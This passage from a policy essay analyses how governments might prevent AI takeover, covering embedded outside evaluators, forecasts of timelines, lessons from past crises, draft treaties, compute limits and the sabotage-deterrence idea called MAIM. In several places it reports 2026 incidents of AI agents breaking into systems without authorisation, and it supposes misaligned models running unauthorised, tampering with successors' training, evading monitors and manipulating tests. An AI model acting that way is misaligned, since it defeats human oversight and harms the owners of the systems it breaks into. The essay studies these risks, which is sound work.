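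This comparison exaggerates the problem, because the companies spend most of their money on data centres, and testing a model costs far less than training one. AISI has found serious problems on its budget. But a regulator has to compete with these companies for staff, and it needs its own computing power to run large tests without the developer's help. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that most regulators have too few staff and too little computing power, and so rely on what developers report or agree to show them.

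Companies also spend money to influence the rules. The digital industry's lobbying in Brussels cost about $175 million in 2025, over 50% more than four years earlier, according to figures that Wilkinson and colleagues cite. That is about twice AISI's budget, though it covers all EU laws affecting the industry, not just those on AI. Governments sometimes lobby on the industry's behalf. While the EU was drafting its AI Act, France and Germany pressed for weaker rules on general-purpose models because they worried about competitiveness.

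### Outside assessors and what they may publish

Governments also depend on companies for information. Pre-release tests miss what happens earlier in development, so Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for putting outside assessors inside the company with the same access as employees. Long before its planned release, a misaligned model might, for example, start running without authorisation inside the company or tamper with its successor's training.

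Anthropic and OpenAI both began doing this in late 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a non-profit evaluator. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish.

Anthropic can still remove non-public information. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, disclose the redactions, and describe what was missing.

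In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-like access. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four groups to work inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Many safety researchers thought the terms fell far short of Altman's promise, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that the assessors couldn't read the company's internal messages and that only two of the groups seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

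The assessors have published many of their terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of the arrangements at OpenAI, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes further details.

| Assessor | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Employee-like access for a team of six | Anthropic may redact non-public information, and METR may reveal that it did |
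| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, training records and staff | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable; Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or its own evidence to publish what employees say |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models; OpenAI decides on requests for more | OpenAI may request redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

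The last restriction on Transluce matters most for takeover, because internal models of this kind carried out the attack on Hugging Face. If Transluce found similar behaviour in an internal model, it could tell OpenAI and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but not the public. Transluce's published terms do not mention reporting to any government.

Even so, these arrangements are an improvement. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to create it, but he argues that it does not keep Altman's promise. Assessors also have the right to say publicly that a redaction affected their conclusions, so a regulator with legal powers, such as the EU's AI Office, can learn which evidence to request. But OpenAI chooses its assessors and approves their staff, and the pilots last only weeks or months, so a government that relied on them would depend on the company's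 continued willingness to let them in.

### Why smaller advanced states hesitate

Most advanced countries have no frontier developer, and they often want access to AI more than regulation. Wilkinson and colleagues explain that these countries' governments expect AI to raise growth and need foreign models, chips and investment to achieve it. They want access even though they might seem to have the most to gain from strict rules, since they share the danger of a takeover but get little of the profit from building the most capable models. Britain's government promised an AI law but has put more effort into attracting American investment. The EU has also moved from safety towards competitiveness, partly out of fear of how Washington would react.

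In June 2026, one letter from the US Commerce Department cut off these countries' access to two of Anthropic's models. A country whose hospitals and banks run on American AI has to consider that it could lose access before it fines an American developer. It may also want early access to new models, and the White House controls much of that access.

Alliances are changing in a similar way. Wilkinson and colleagues describe Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on the AI supply chain, as a coalition built on members' economic capabilities instead of shared democratic values. They cite the researcher Anton Leicht, who thinks such a coalition may eventually be stronger than one based on values. Each member has something the others need, which gives it some bargaining power, but it also has something to lose if it antagonizes the US government.

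A coalition of smaller states would be harder to punish or ignore. A developer that earns 3% of its revenue in one country may prefer to leave rather than accept an expensive inspection, but it would lose ten times as much revenue by leaving a coalition that shares the same rules and accounts for 30%. The members could require any company selling to them to report incidents, admit inspectors and prove that it can shut down its models, including those it uses only internally.

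Some of these states also make things that every frontier developer needs. ASML, which makes the machines used to produce advanced chips, is Dutch, and two of the three main makers of AI memory are South Korean. The Dutch and South Korean governments could block sales to anyone who did not register their advanced chips. But they would struggle to do so against American wishes, because ASML's machines contain American parts and South Korea depends on the United States for its defence.

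Less confrontational steps would be easier. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that middle powers such as Canada, the Netherlands, Singapore and Switzerland could offer neutral places to negotiate, and states could share facilities for investigating incidents. A determined coalition could set a binding limit for its members, check compliance at home and exclude companies that broke the limit. But it could not stop an American or Chinese developer willing to lose customers in those countries, as a company close to building a decisive technology might be.

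### How near is the danger?

Governments are also unlikely to accept expensive limits while experts disagree widely about whether a takeover is likely or close. On 10 November 2026, two groups of researchers published almost opposite views.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks there is very little time. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean an AI so good that a leading company would rather lose all its human researchers than give it up. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

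Their most important evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI alone speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.7 (roughly 2<sup>0.8</sup>). In August, the chance of so large an effect by November was less than 4% even in their most aggressive model.

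This is serious evidence, but it is uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, which by the same calculation would put AI's contribution between about 1.2 and 2.4. Outsiders cannot properly check the estimate because Anthropic redacted so much of the evidence behind it. Lifland and colleagues warn that they published quickly and may have made mistakes.

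Their forecasting record is mixed. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had been about 65% as fast as their best-known scenario predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75%. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had hardly changed, but three months later they revised them sharply. That is a reasonable response to surprising data, but a government planning a treaty would want more stable forecasts.

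In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that AI will transform society but expect people and organisations to set the pace. A hospital or a court takes years to change how it works, however capable the software is. Kapoor and Narayanan developed this view in an April 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI to electricity and the internet and rejects treating it as a separate species. In the 2026 piece, all three writers want better evidence on whether AI will automate AI research, a possibility they do not dismiss.

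Much of the disagreement depends on whether those slow institutions would also slow down a dangerous AI system. Research inside an AI company can speed up without waiting for hospitals or courts to adopt anything. But an AI that excelled at research would still need control of power grids, armies and money, which people would normally have to give it. The agents of summer 2026 got around this by breaking into systems whose owners had never adopted them. They held that access only briefly and gained little from it. The break-ins therefore do not settle the question, but they make slow institutions look like weaker protection than they did a year earlier.

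Lifland and colleagues want companies, ideally the whole industry, to pause or greatly slow frontier development, and governments to then reach an international agreement. They think no company is on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would be extremely dangerous. A treaty that takes five years to negotiate would come too late on their timetable, so they put the pause first.

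Kapoor and colleagues want reformed institutions and many layers of defence, of which alignment is only one. Resilience, which they call the most neglected layer, means helping society withstand attacks and failures, for example through better-protected computers, backup systems and rehearsed emergency plans. A government that agrees with them may reasonably put domestic rules and resilience ahead of a global regime. It can do most of this work without agreement from China or the United States. A country that protects its power grid is safer whatever its rivals do, so an arms race is no reason to skip the work.

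Resilience would have helped against every AI break-in so far. It is a less convincing answer to takeover, because the same defences might not hold against a much more capable system. How much weight a government should give that possibility depends on probabilities that experts cannot agree on.

Those probabilities vary widely. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that human extinction is the expected outcome if anyone builds superintelligent AI with current methods. It quotes Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton's estimates of a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years and a risk of "more than 50%" with no date given. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, is more worried about people using AI to oppress or kill other people. None of these figures comes from a tested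 method, because there is no record of past takeovers to learn from.

More facts would narrow the dispute but not end it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models posed a low risk of catastrophe in mid-July, but thought they might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. The two disagreed even though METR had seen a private version of Anthropic's report and extensive other data. If a company and a friendly reviewer can disagree about whether a model has crossed a line, rival governments will too. Still, both Lifland's group and Kapoor's need better information about how much AI is speeding up AI research, so a law requiring companies to disclose it would make sense on either view.

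### What earlier crises changed

Wilkinson and colleagues argue that a crisis can break this kind of deadlock by making inaction a worse option than cooperation. The possible AI crises they list include a financial collapse, misuse of autonomous weapons and a model failure that shows people had less control than they thought. They do not want a crisis, and they stress that its effects depend on preparation.

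The Chernobyl disaster is their most encouraging example, though they discuss it only briefly. A reactor in Soviet Ukraine exploded in April 1986, and fallout spread across Europe. Five months later, the United States and the Soviet Union both signed new treaties on reporting nuclear accidents and helping the victims. Negotiators could move quickly because the International Atomic Energy Agency already existed and had drafted guidelines on both subjects. But the treaties only required governments to warn one another about accidents and did not limit what kind of reactor anyone could build.

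In the financial crisis of 2007–08, all the major economies suffered at once and experts broadly understood how the damage was spreading. Governments created the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system, and agreed on the Basel III standards, which require banks to hold more capital against losses. Basel III is not a treaty, but national regulators put it into domestic law, which suggests that rules on AI might also become enforceable without a treaty. Poorer countries had little say in these reforms, although the crisis had hurt them too.

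In May 2017, WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded payment, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. A researcher stopped the spread that evening by registering a web address, but the attack cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Britain reorganised its response to cyber-attacks afterwards, but international rules changed very little because no international body had the authority to act or a plan ready.

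COVID-19 was far worse than any of these and led to less cooperation than its scale seemed to warrant. The official death toll is more than 7 million, and estimates of the full toll start at about 19 million. Governments fought over the origin of the virus and over vaccines, and the WHO could not make them cooperate. Wilkinson and colleagues judge that even the later Pandemic Agreement leaves critical matters vague or non-binding.

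They conclude from these cases that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules when its cause is clear, it harms all the major powers alike, experts in the field already have authority, and suitable institutions already exist. These conditions are plausible, but a few hand-picked cases cannot prove them. One of their own examples also suggests that a crisis isn't always necessary. American officials drafted an amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, years before governments adopted a version of it in 2016. Preparation and patient diplomacy were enough to get it adopted without a sudden disaster.

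### Did the 2026 incidents open the way?

| Event | Harm to the major powers | Agreement about the cause | Existing institutions | International result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Fallout across much of Europe | Broad | A UN-linked nuclear agency | Treaties on accident reports and assistance within five months |
| Financial crisis, 2007–08 | All major economies at once | Broad | Central banks, finance ministries, the G20 | A monitoring board and stricter bank standards |
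| WannaCry, 2017 | Widespread but brief | Broad | Strong in Britain, weak internationally | Slightly clearer norms |
| COVID-19 | Severe everywhere | Bitterly disputed | WHO, without enforcement powers | A weak agreement |
| AI break-ins, 2026 | Limited, with China little affected | Disputed: misalignment or negligence | Regulators in the EU and US; a UN panel without powers | Voluntary declarations and a US–China incident channel |

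The AI break-ins met few of the conditions. Nobody is known to have died, the known victims were mostly companies, and China had no comparable public case. But the break-ins were the kind of event Wilkinson and colleagues meant by failures that expose a gap in human control, so it would be hard to justify excluding them after the fact.

They did change politics quickly. Within about four months, the White House negotiated a safety accord with six companies, the United States and China set up their incident channel, and the Paris Call named loss of control as a danger. Before the summer, the Trump administration had shown little interest in any of this. Existing bodies also acted faster than new ones, as Wilkinson and colleagues would expect. The EU's AI Office and the US Federal Trade Commission used legal powers they already had, while the common framework promised in Paris has not yet been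 created.

Governments did not accept a binding limit, or even a binding duty to warn one another. By the same point after Chernobyl, negotiators had nearly finished a treaty creating a duty to warn. The incidents therefore suggest that a shock can put a neglected danger on leaders' agendas and set existing regulators to work. They are also some evidence that a frightening near miss won't be enough to produce enforceable rules, though it is still early, since Basel III took about two years. They provide little evidence about how governments would respond to a disaster that killed thousands of people in both the United States and China.

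Such a disaster might also make cooperation harder. If an American company's agent shut down Chinese hospitals, Beijing might suspect an attack, and both governments might put more AI into their armed forces. The response could also address the wrong danger. If a terrorist used AI to make a weapon, for instance, governments might restrict what the public can ask a model without restricting companies' internal research.

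A crisis could help prevent a takeover only if it were bad enough to change minds in Washington and Beijing, mild enough for people to recover, and early enough to leave time for negotiation. On Kapoor and colleagues' view, there may be years and several smaller failures to learn from, but if Lifland and colleagues are right, there may be only months between the first unmistakable warning and a system that nobody can stop.

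That makes preparation more valuable on the shorter timetable. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend drafting treaties in advance, with modules that negotiators can adapt to events, and giving AI safety institutes a formal role in emergencies. They also want hotlines between governments and tested ways to shut models down. The incident channel and the Paris Call's promise of shutdown mechanisms are a start on both. But neither the United States nor China has published a draft treaty that negotiators could use immediately after a disaster.

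## What enforceable agreements have been proposed, and would they work?

Researchers have written a draft treaty against AI takeover. Others have proposed a simpler ban, agreements to slow development, or limits that AI companies would adopt together. Still others would rely on the threat of sabotage instead of a treaty. The draft treaty is by far the most detailed proposal and would probably do the most to prevent a takeover if governments adopted it soon, but it requires much more than any government has offered.

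### A draft treaty with numbers

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes that states stop anyone from building superintelligence. It defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that capability, so the proposed limits apply to computing power and chips, which inspectors can measure.

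| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Banned |
| Adding more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP of training to an existing model | Banned |
| Training with between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Allowed with advance approval and monitoring |
| Training with less than 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | Allowed |
| Keeping chips with more computing power than 16 H100s in one cluster | Allowed only in a monitored facility |

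These limits are low. The ban begins at a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk, above which developers only take on extra duties. A company with 20,000 chips, like the one in the earlier example of a model under three laws, would reach the ban's limit in about a day and a half. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, so training a similar model would be illegal. People could keep using existing models.

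The chip limit is meant to stop anyone from doing a banned training run slowly and out of sight. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need about five years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, assuming each chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations per second. But they would reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in only 18 days, so someone could still complete a run of that size, which would require approval, with no inspector nearby.

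*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a closely related version on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives countries 120 days to find all larger clusters and bring them into declared facilities. Owners of big data centres could mostly declare their existing sites. Universities and small companies would have a harder time, because three ordinary AI servers in one building would exceed the limit.

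### Why the draft also restricts research

A fixed cap on computing power becomes less effective as researchers find ways to get the same capability from less of it. This progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

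They would therefore ban or supervise research into better training methods, more efficient AI chips, training on scattered or consumer computers, and alternatives to machine learning. Larger permitted runs could use only techniques on an approved list. Officials would interview researchers and, according to the website version, might also track where former AI researchers work and live. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but think that limiting only computing power would leave the other route to superintelligence open.

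Scher and colleagues' reasoning is sound, but it may be going out of date. They wanted a halt to begin before AI systems could automate much of AI research. A year later, METR estimated that AI was responsible for most of a doubling in the pace of progress at Anthropic. Since the draft agreement lets people keep using existing models, a company could use thousands of copies for forbidden research, and interviews with its human staff might not reveal it. Inspectors would have to monitor what people use models for as well as what they train. Scher and colleagues concede that this would be more invasive, and their draft concentrates on training.

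### Who would be in charge

The United States and China would lead the coalition through an executive council, which other countries could join later. A technical body would track chips, review training plans and order pauses if a model showed worrying abilities. Any training run that required approval would need it from both American and Chinese inspectors on site, whatever country it took place in. A Chinese inspector could therefore block a Canadian university's project unless the technical body had exempted that kind of work.

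The council would decide by consensus, including on whether to approve surprise inspections. Either government could apparently veto an inspection of itself, leaving the other to rely on spies and satellites. The version on the book's website would instead create an International Superintelligence Agency, with a council of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected countries. A majority of the council could order an inspection, and the suspected country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. That rule is better for catching a powerful country that cheats, but Washington and Beijing would be much less likely to accept a council that could outvote them.

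Scher and colleagues expect most other countries to follow if the United States and China lead. Members would get security guarantees and access to computing power for permitted uses, and would refuse to sell AI chips or chip-making equipment to countries that stayed out. If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions and then take what the draft calls "Protective Actions". In the website version, these include cyber-attacks, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres, and members could use them against one another as well as against outsiders.

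The proposal is so broad because a narrower one would soon fail. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. They admit that "there does not yet exist the political will" for their agreement. They suggest working up to it in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building, which is how arms control has usually developed.

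### Ban first, define later

*We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026), by the founder of the campaign group ControlAI, argues that the United States should ban superintelligence at home and then build an international agreement on the principle of "trust but verify". Members would respond to violations with export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence. The proposal leaves most of the detail to governments.

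In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, former British defence secretary Des Browne proposes that Britain first ban superintelligent AI on its own soil, and that a coalition of states then work for a worldwide ban. He argues that no government has an interest in a technology that would strip every state of its sovereignty.

A ban like this is easier to explain to voters than a limit measured in FLOP, and it has attracted unusually varied support. Miotti lists Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, who advised Donald Trump, among those who called for one in 2025. But it is hard to enforce as it stands, because officials could confirm that a model was superintelligent only after someone had built it, which would be too late. Legislators would have to restrict something measurable instead, which would reopen the arguments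 over thresholds, research and inspection. A British ban would also restrain few companies apart from Google DeepMind, which might move the work abroad, so it would be useful mainly as an example for other countries.

### Agreeing when to brake

In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026), Harvard Kennedy School fellow Shlomit Wagman proposes conditional slowdowns or pauses rather than a permanent limit. She argues that the two governments need only agree on which outcomes would be catastrophic for both, such as AI that copies itself or escapes oversight. They would choose warning signs in advance, and if these appeared faster than safeguards could keep up, both would slow or pause particular kinds of work.

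She lists possible warning signs, including AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, a sudden rise in computing use, and methods that make it harder for people to see what a system is doing. She accepts that perfect verification is impossible. The aim would be to make cheating "sufficiently detectable, and sufficiently costly" that keeping the agreement is the better choice.

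This plan is politically easier than a permanent halt because neither government would have to stop anything on signing. The difficulty would come in deciding when to pause. Suppose the two sides had agreed to do so once AI doubled the speed of research at any company. METR estimated that AI had about doubled it at Anthropic, with a wide margin of error. Anthropic could say it was below the threshold, China could say it was far above, and the evidence would not settle the dispute. Such an agreement would need exact measures and somebody with the authority to interpret them.

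Governments might be able to punish cheating without a treaty by borrowing a method from the Financial Action Task Force, where Wagman chaired a risk group. The task force sets standards against money laundering and publishes lists of countries with weak controls, and banks elsewhere then treat business with those countries as risky. Governments could similarly restrict chips and cloud services for countries that failed an AI review. This might work well against a small state, but much less well against the United States or China, which supply the technology that others need.

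Martin and Kelly propose constraints on how companies develop and deploy AI. Developers would report on their compliance, and independent auditors would check it. Rules that apply during development could cover internal models, which most existing laws barely touch. They would not solve the problem between states, because an American law of this kind would reassure China only if China trusted the auditors, and the same is true of a Chinese law and the United States.

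### A limit the companies could share

Some of the people building frontier AI now want limits too. In September 2026, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly. The same month, OpenAI's chief scientist called for "widely mandated safety bars for continued development" in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026). He thought auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce these bars, and hoped companies would slow down voluntarily until they did.

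In November, he suggested more specifically in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers agree on common limits, based partly on a measure called perplexity, and not cross a limit until they had reached a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One milestone would be a replacement for today's main monitoring method, reading a model's written reasoning, which is becoming less reliable.

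Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For each token (a word or part of one) in a passage, the model gives a probability *p* to the token that comes next. The log-perplexity is the average of −log *p* over the passage, and a lower figure means better prediction. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes Pachocki as expecting "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7. With natural logarithms, this means the model's average uncertainty at each token is about the same as in a choice between two equally likely options.

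Researchers can calculate log-perplexity exactly and compare it across years, which they can't do with most tests of ability. But *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A developer would have taken about 11 months to get from 0.7 to 0.68 at the old rate but would take about seven weeks at the new one, which leaves little time to negotiate.

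Companies also divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers Anthropic's figure for the same ability. Measuring prediction per character instead of per token would fix this. Choosing the text to test on is harder, because OpenAI took its figures from its own private code. Other companies would need access to a shared sample, and no company could be allowed to train on it.

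Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied within two weeks in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but identified three drawbacks. Perplexity reflects only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and misses the reinforcement learning that follows, in which it learns to solve problems by trial and reward. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Kaplan noted that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, had almost the same pretraining result but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of overall ability. A limit on perplexity would also have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 scored higher.

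His other two points are about how companies would respond. A developer could change its training to worsen the perplexity figure without making the model worse. Or it could put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. He would also track a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. This set of metrics is better for preventing a takeover, though the last two are much harder to measure than perplexity.

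Remarkably, two fierce competitors published sensitive data to discuss a shared limit, but they have not agreed on a figure, and the limit would bind nobody. In *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises* (Fauchet, 2026), an engineering professor objects that "voluntary limits reward whoever ignores them". He wants the companies to agree on limits and then take them to governments, including China's. This order makes some sense, because a government could copy a working industry standard into law much faster than it could invent one.

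### Sabotage in place of a treaty

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposes a different answer. It argues that governments will not let a rival build superintelligence unopposed. A rival that kept control of it could dominate everyone else, and one that lost control would endanger everyone, so other states would have good reason to disable the project first. The paper calls the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither side would launch a nuclear attack because both would be destroyed.

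The sabotage could begin quietly, with spies inside a company or tampering with its training runs, then escalate to open cyber-attacks on power supplies and cooling systems, and finally to missile strikes on data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that states already have these means, so the standoff doesn't require a treaty or trust. They suggest making it safer by explaining in advance which actions would provoke which responses, and by building data centres away from cities.

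The threat works only if states can detect a dangerous project in time. In the two-state game described earlier, at the lower level of risk, a state gets 8 from racing alone and 6 from holding back. Suppose its rival would find and disable its project with probability *p*, leaving the state with 0. Racing is then worth 8(1 − *p*), so the state does better to hold back if *p* is above 25%, which is not a demanding standard. The threat is weakest against a state that expects superintelligence to let it dominate the world. If the state valued that outcome at 98 instead of 8, *p* would have to be above about 94%.

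Reaching 94% would be difficult. Satellites reveal little about what a data centre is computing, and a breakthrough in methods might leave no visible trace. A missile launch in the Cold War was unmistakable, but AI projects advance gradually, and no particular week of progress clearly justifies an attack.

The other serious objection is that attacks could escalate. Two nuclear powers would be attacking each other's most valuable industry on the basis of secret intelligence, and the victim might not know who was responsible or how far the attacks would go. AI agents also add to the risk, because Beijing could mistake a break-in by a company's runaway agents for American sabotage and retaliate.

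Defenders of MAIM can reply that it describes how states will behave whether or not anyone approves. They may be right, since governments have sabotaged rivals' weapons programmes before. But the risk of sabotage is a reason to agree on limits. States that know the limits can stay within them, and inspectors can show that a suspicious data centre is harmless before anyone attacks it. The MIRI draft keeps the threat of force and adds agreed limits and inspections. MAIM alone also gives a government little reason to restrain its own companies until a rival objects, and by then their AI systems might already be out of control.

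### How good is the nuclear comparison?

Miotti and Fauchet both point out that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. This is weaker evidence for treaties than it seems, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) did not take effect until 1970, and advocates of deterrence say it explains the same record. Browne, who spent years working on disarmament, attributes the record partly to luck.

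The number of nuclear states is better evidence that a treaty can work. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and today nine do. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 members. Five of them may keep their weapons but must negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, while the rest agreed not to acquire them in return for help with civilian nuclear technology. Alliances and the cost of a weapons programme also discouraged countries from building nuclear weapons, so the low number is not due to the treaty alone.

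The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons do not use civilian nuclear material to make them. It can do this because a bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are scarce and difficult to make. Inspectors weigh the material, seal its containers, film the rooms where it is stored and swab surfaces for traces of it. The agency had existed for 13 years when the NPT took effect, so governments did not have to create a new inspectorate.

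Even with these advantages, Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while it was an NPT member in apparent good standing. Inspectors discovered how large the programme was only after the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA then gained wider powers in countries that agreed to them, including access to undeclared sites. The agency had time to learn from its failure because Iraq had not yet built a bomb.

AI chips are the nearest equivalent to uranium, but the comparison fails in several ways. The IAEA assumes that a country needs about 8 kilograms of plutonium for a first bomb. That amount is fairly stable because it depends on physics, while the computing needed for a given AI ability keeps falling. A stolen model can also be copied thousands of times, unlike a stolen bomb. Browne adds that a nuclear weapon is "an instrument rather than an agent", so it cannot improve itself or resist being switched off.

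The NPT can also tolerate failures that a superintelligence treaty might not. India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining the NPT, and North Korea built them after leaving it. Four failures in half a century is a respectable record for a treaty against nuclear weapons, but Scher and colleagues argue that a single failure would be too many for superintelligence. Their draft therefore authorises force, which the NPT does not.

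The NPT mainly restrained countries that had no nuclear weapons. An AI treaty would have to restrain the countries leading in AI, so the agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union are a closer precedent. In 1974 they agreed to cap underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, a numerical limit on their own weapons development that resembles a FLOP threshold. The treaty did not enter into force until 1990, after they had improved its verification. START, which limited each side to 6,000 deployed warheads, took nine years of on-and-off negotiations.

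These treaties show that bitter rivals can accept numerical limits and inspections. But each side already had far more weapons than it needed to destroy the other, so a limit did not reduce its security much. Under an AI agreement, the United States would be giving up a lead it thinks might be decisive.

Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, but China claims the island as its territory and would object to its signing a treaty as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest solving this problem with an arrangement for chips like the one used for nuclear inspections. Taiwan is not a member of the NPT, but IAEA inspectors work there under an arrangement that includes the United States.

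### Objections to a binding regime

Critics say somebody would cheat. Inspectors might miss a hidden cluster, but a country could also break the agreement openly. Under the MIRI draft, chips would stay in monitored data centres, running permitted models. A government that threw out the inspectors and took over a site with 100,000 H100s could finish a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, a hundred times the limit, in about a month. Scher and colleagues recognise this danger. Destroying the chips would lengthen the warning time to perhaps a decade, but people would lose the use of existing AI, so the draft relies on other countries to act quickly. They could cut off the site's power within a month, but they might not agree to do it in that time.

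Wagman replies that an agreement only has to make cheating not worth the risk. This is convincing for a government that weighs risks against benefits, but less convincing for one that believes it is about to lose a war, or that trusts its own scientists to control whatever they build.

A halt would also lead to deaths by delaying cures. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and recalls that his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. Scher and colleagues would allow AI for particular purposes, such as medicine and self-driving cars, but the halt they propose might last for decades.

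Whether a halt would do more good than harm depends mostly on the size of the danger. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, as a rough calculation, that unrestricted AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, and that a halt would cut the risk of extinction by half. If the risk is 10%, the halt saves an expected 400 million of the 8 billion people now alive, which outweighs 60 years of delay. If the risk is 0.1%, it saves an expected 4 million, and eight months of delay would cancel the benefit. Counting future generations would favour caution at either level of risk. But these estimates depend on a treaty halving the danger, and one that only careful countries obeyed might not reduce it at all.

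Another objection is that such an agreement would concentrate power. The MIRI draft would place the world's AI chips under supervision, give two governments a veto over everyone else, and have officials monitor scientists. One of those governments already uses AI to monitor its own population. Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is more dangerous, because one to ten people might control an aligned superintelligence. They would limit abuse by defining the inspectors' powers narrowly and sharing control among countries.

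Their comparison is fair if superintelligence is close. If it is decades away, the world would be under surveillance long before it needed the protection. An agreement that expired unless governments renewed it would reduce that risk, but it would also encourage impatient governments to wait for it to lapse.

The most serious objection is that enforcement could start a war. The website version of the draft bases its Protective Actions on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter. The Charter recognises that right when "an armed attack occurs", and most lawyers would not count a training run as an armed attack. Under the draft, anyone who exceeds its limits without permission is also presumed to be trying to build superintelligence. A drug company that secretly used twice the permitted computing power could therefore make its country a lawful target.

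As safeguards, the draft gives a country accused of cheating five days to explain itself and says members should normally try sanctions before force. Force can also backfire. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, Iraq responded by putting more money and people into a secret weapons programme. No country could safely bomb data centres in the United States, China or Russia, so the harshest penalties would be usable mainly against weaker countries. The main penalty for the strongest countries would be that the others stopped observing the agreement's limits too.

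### How the proposals score

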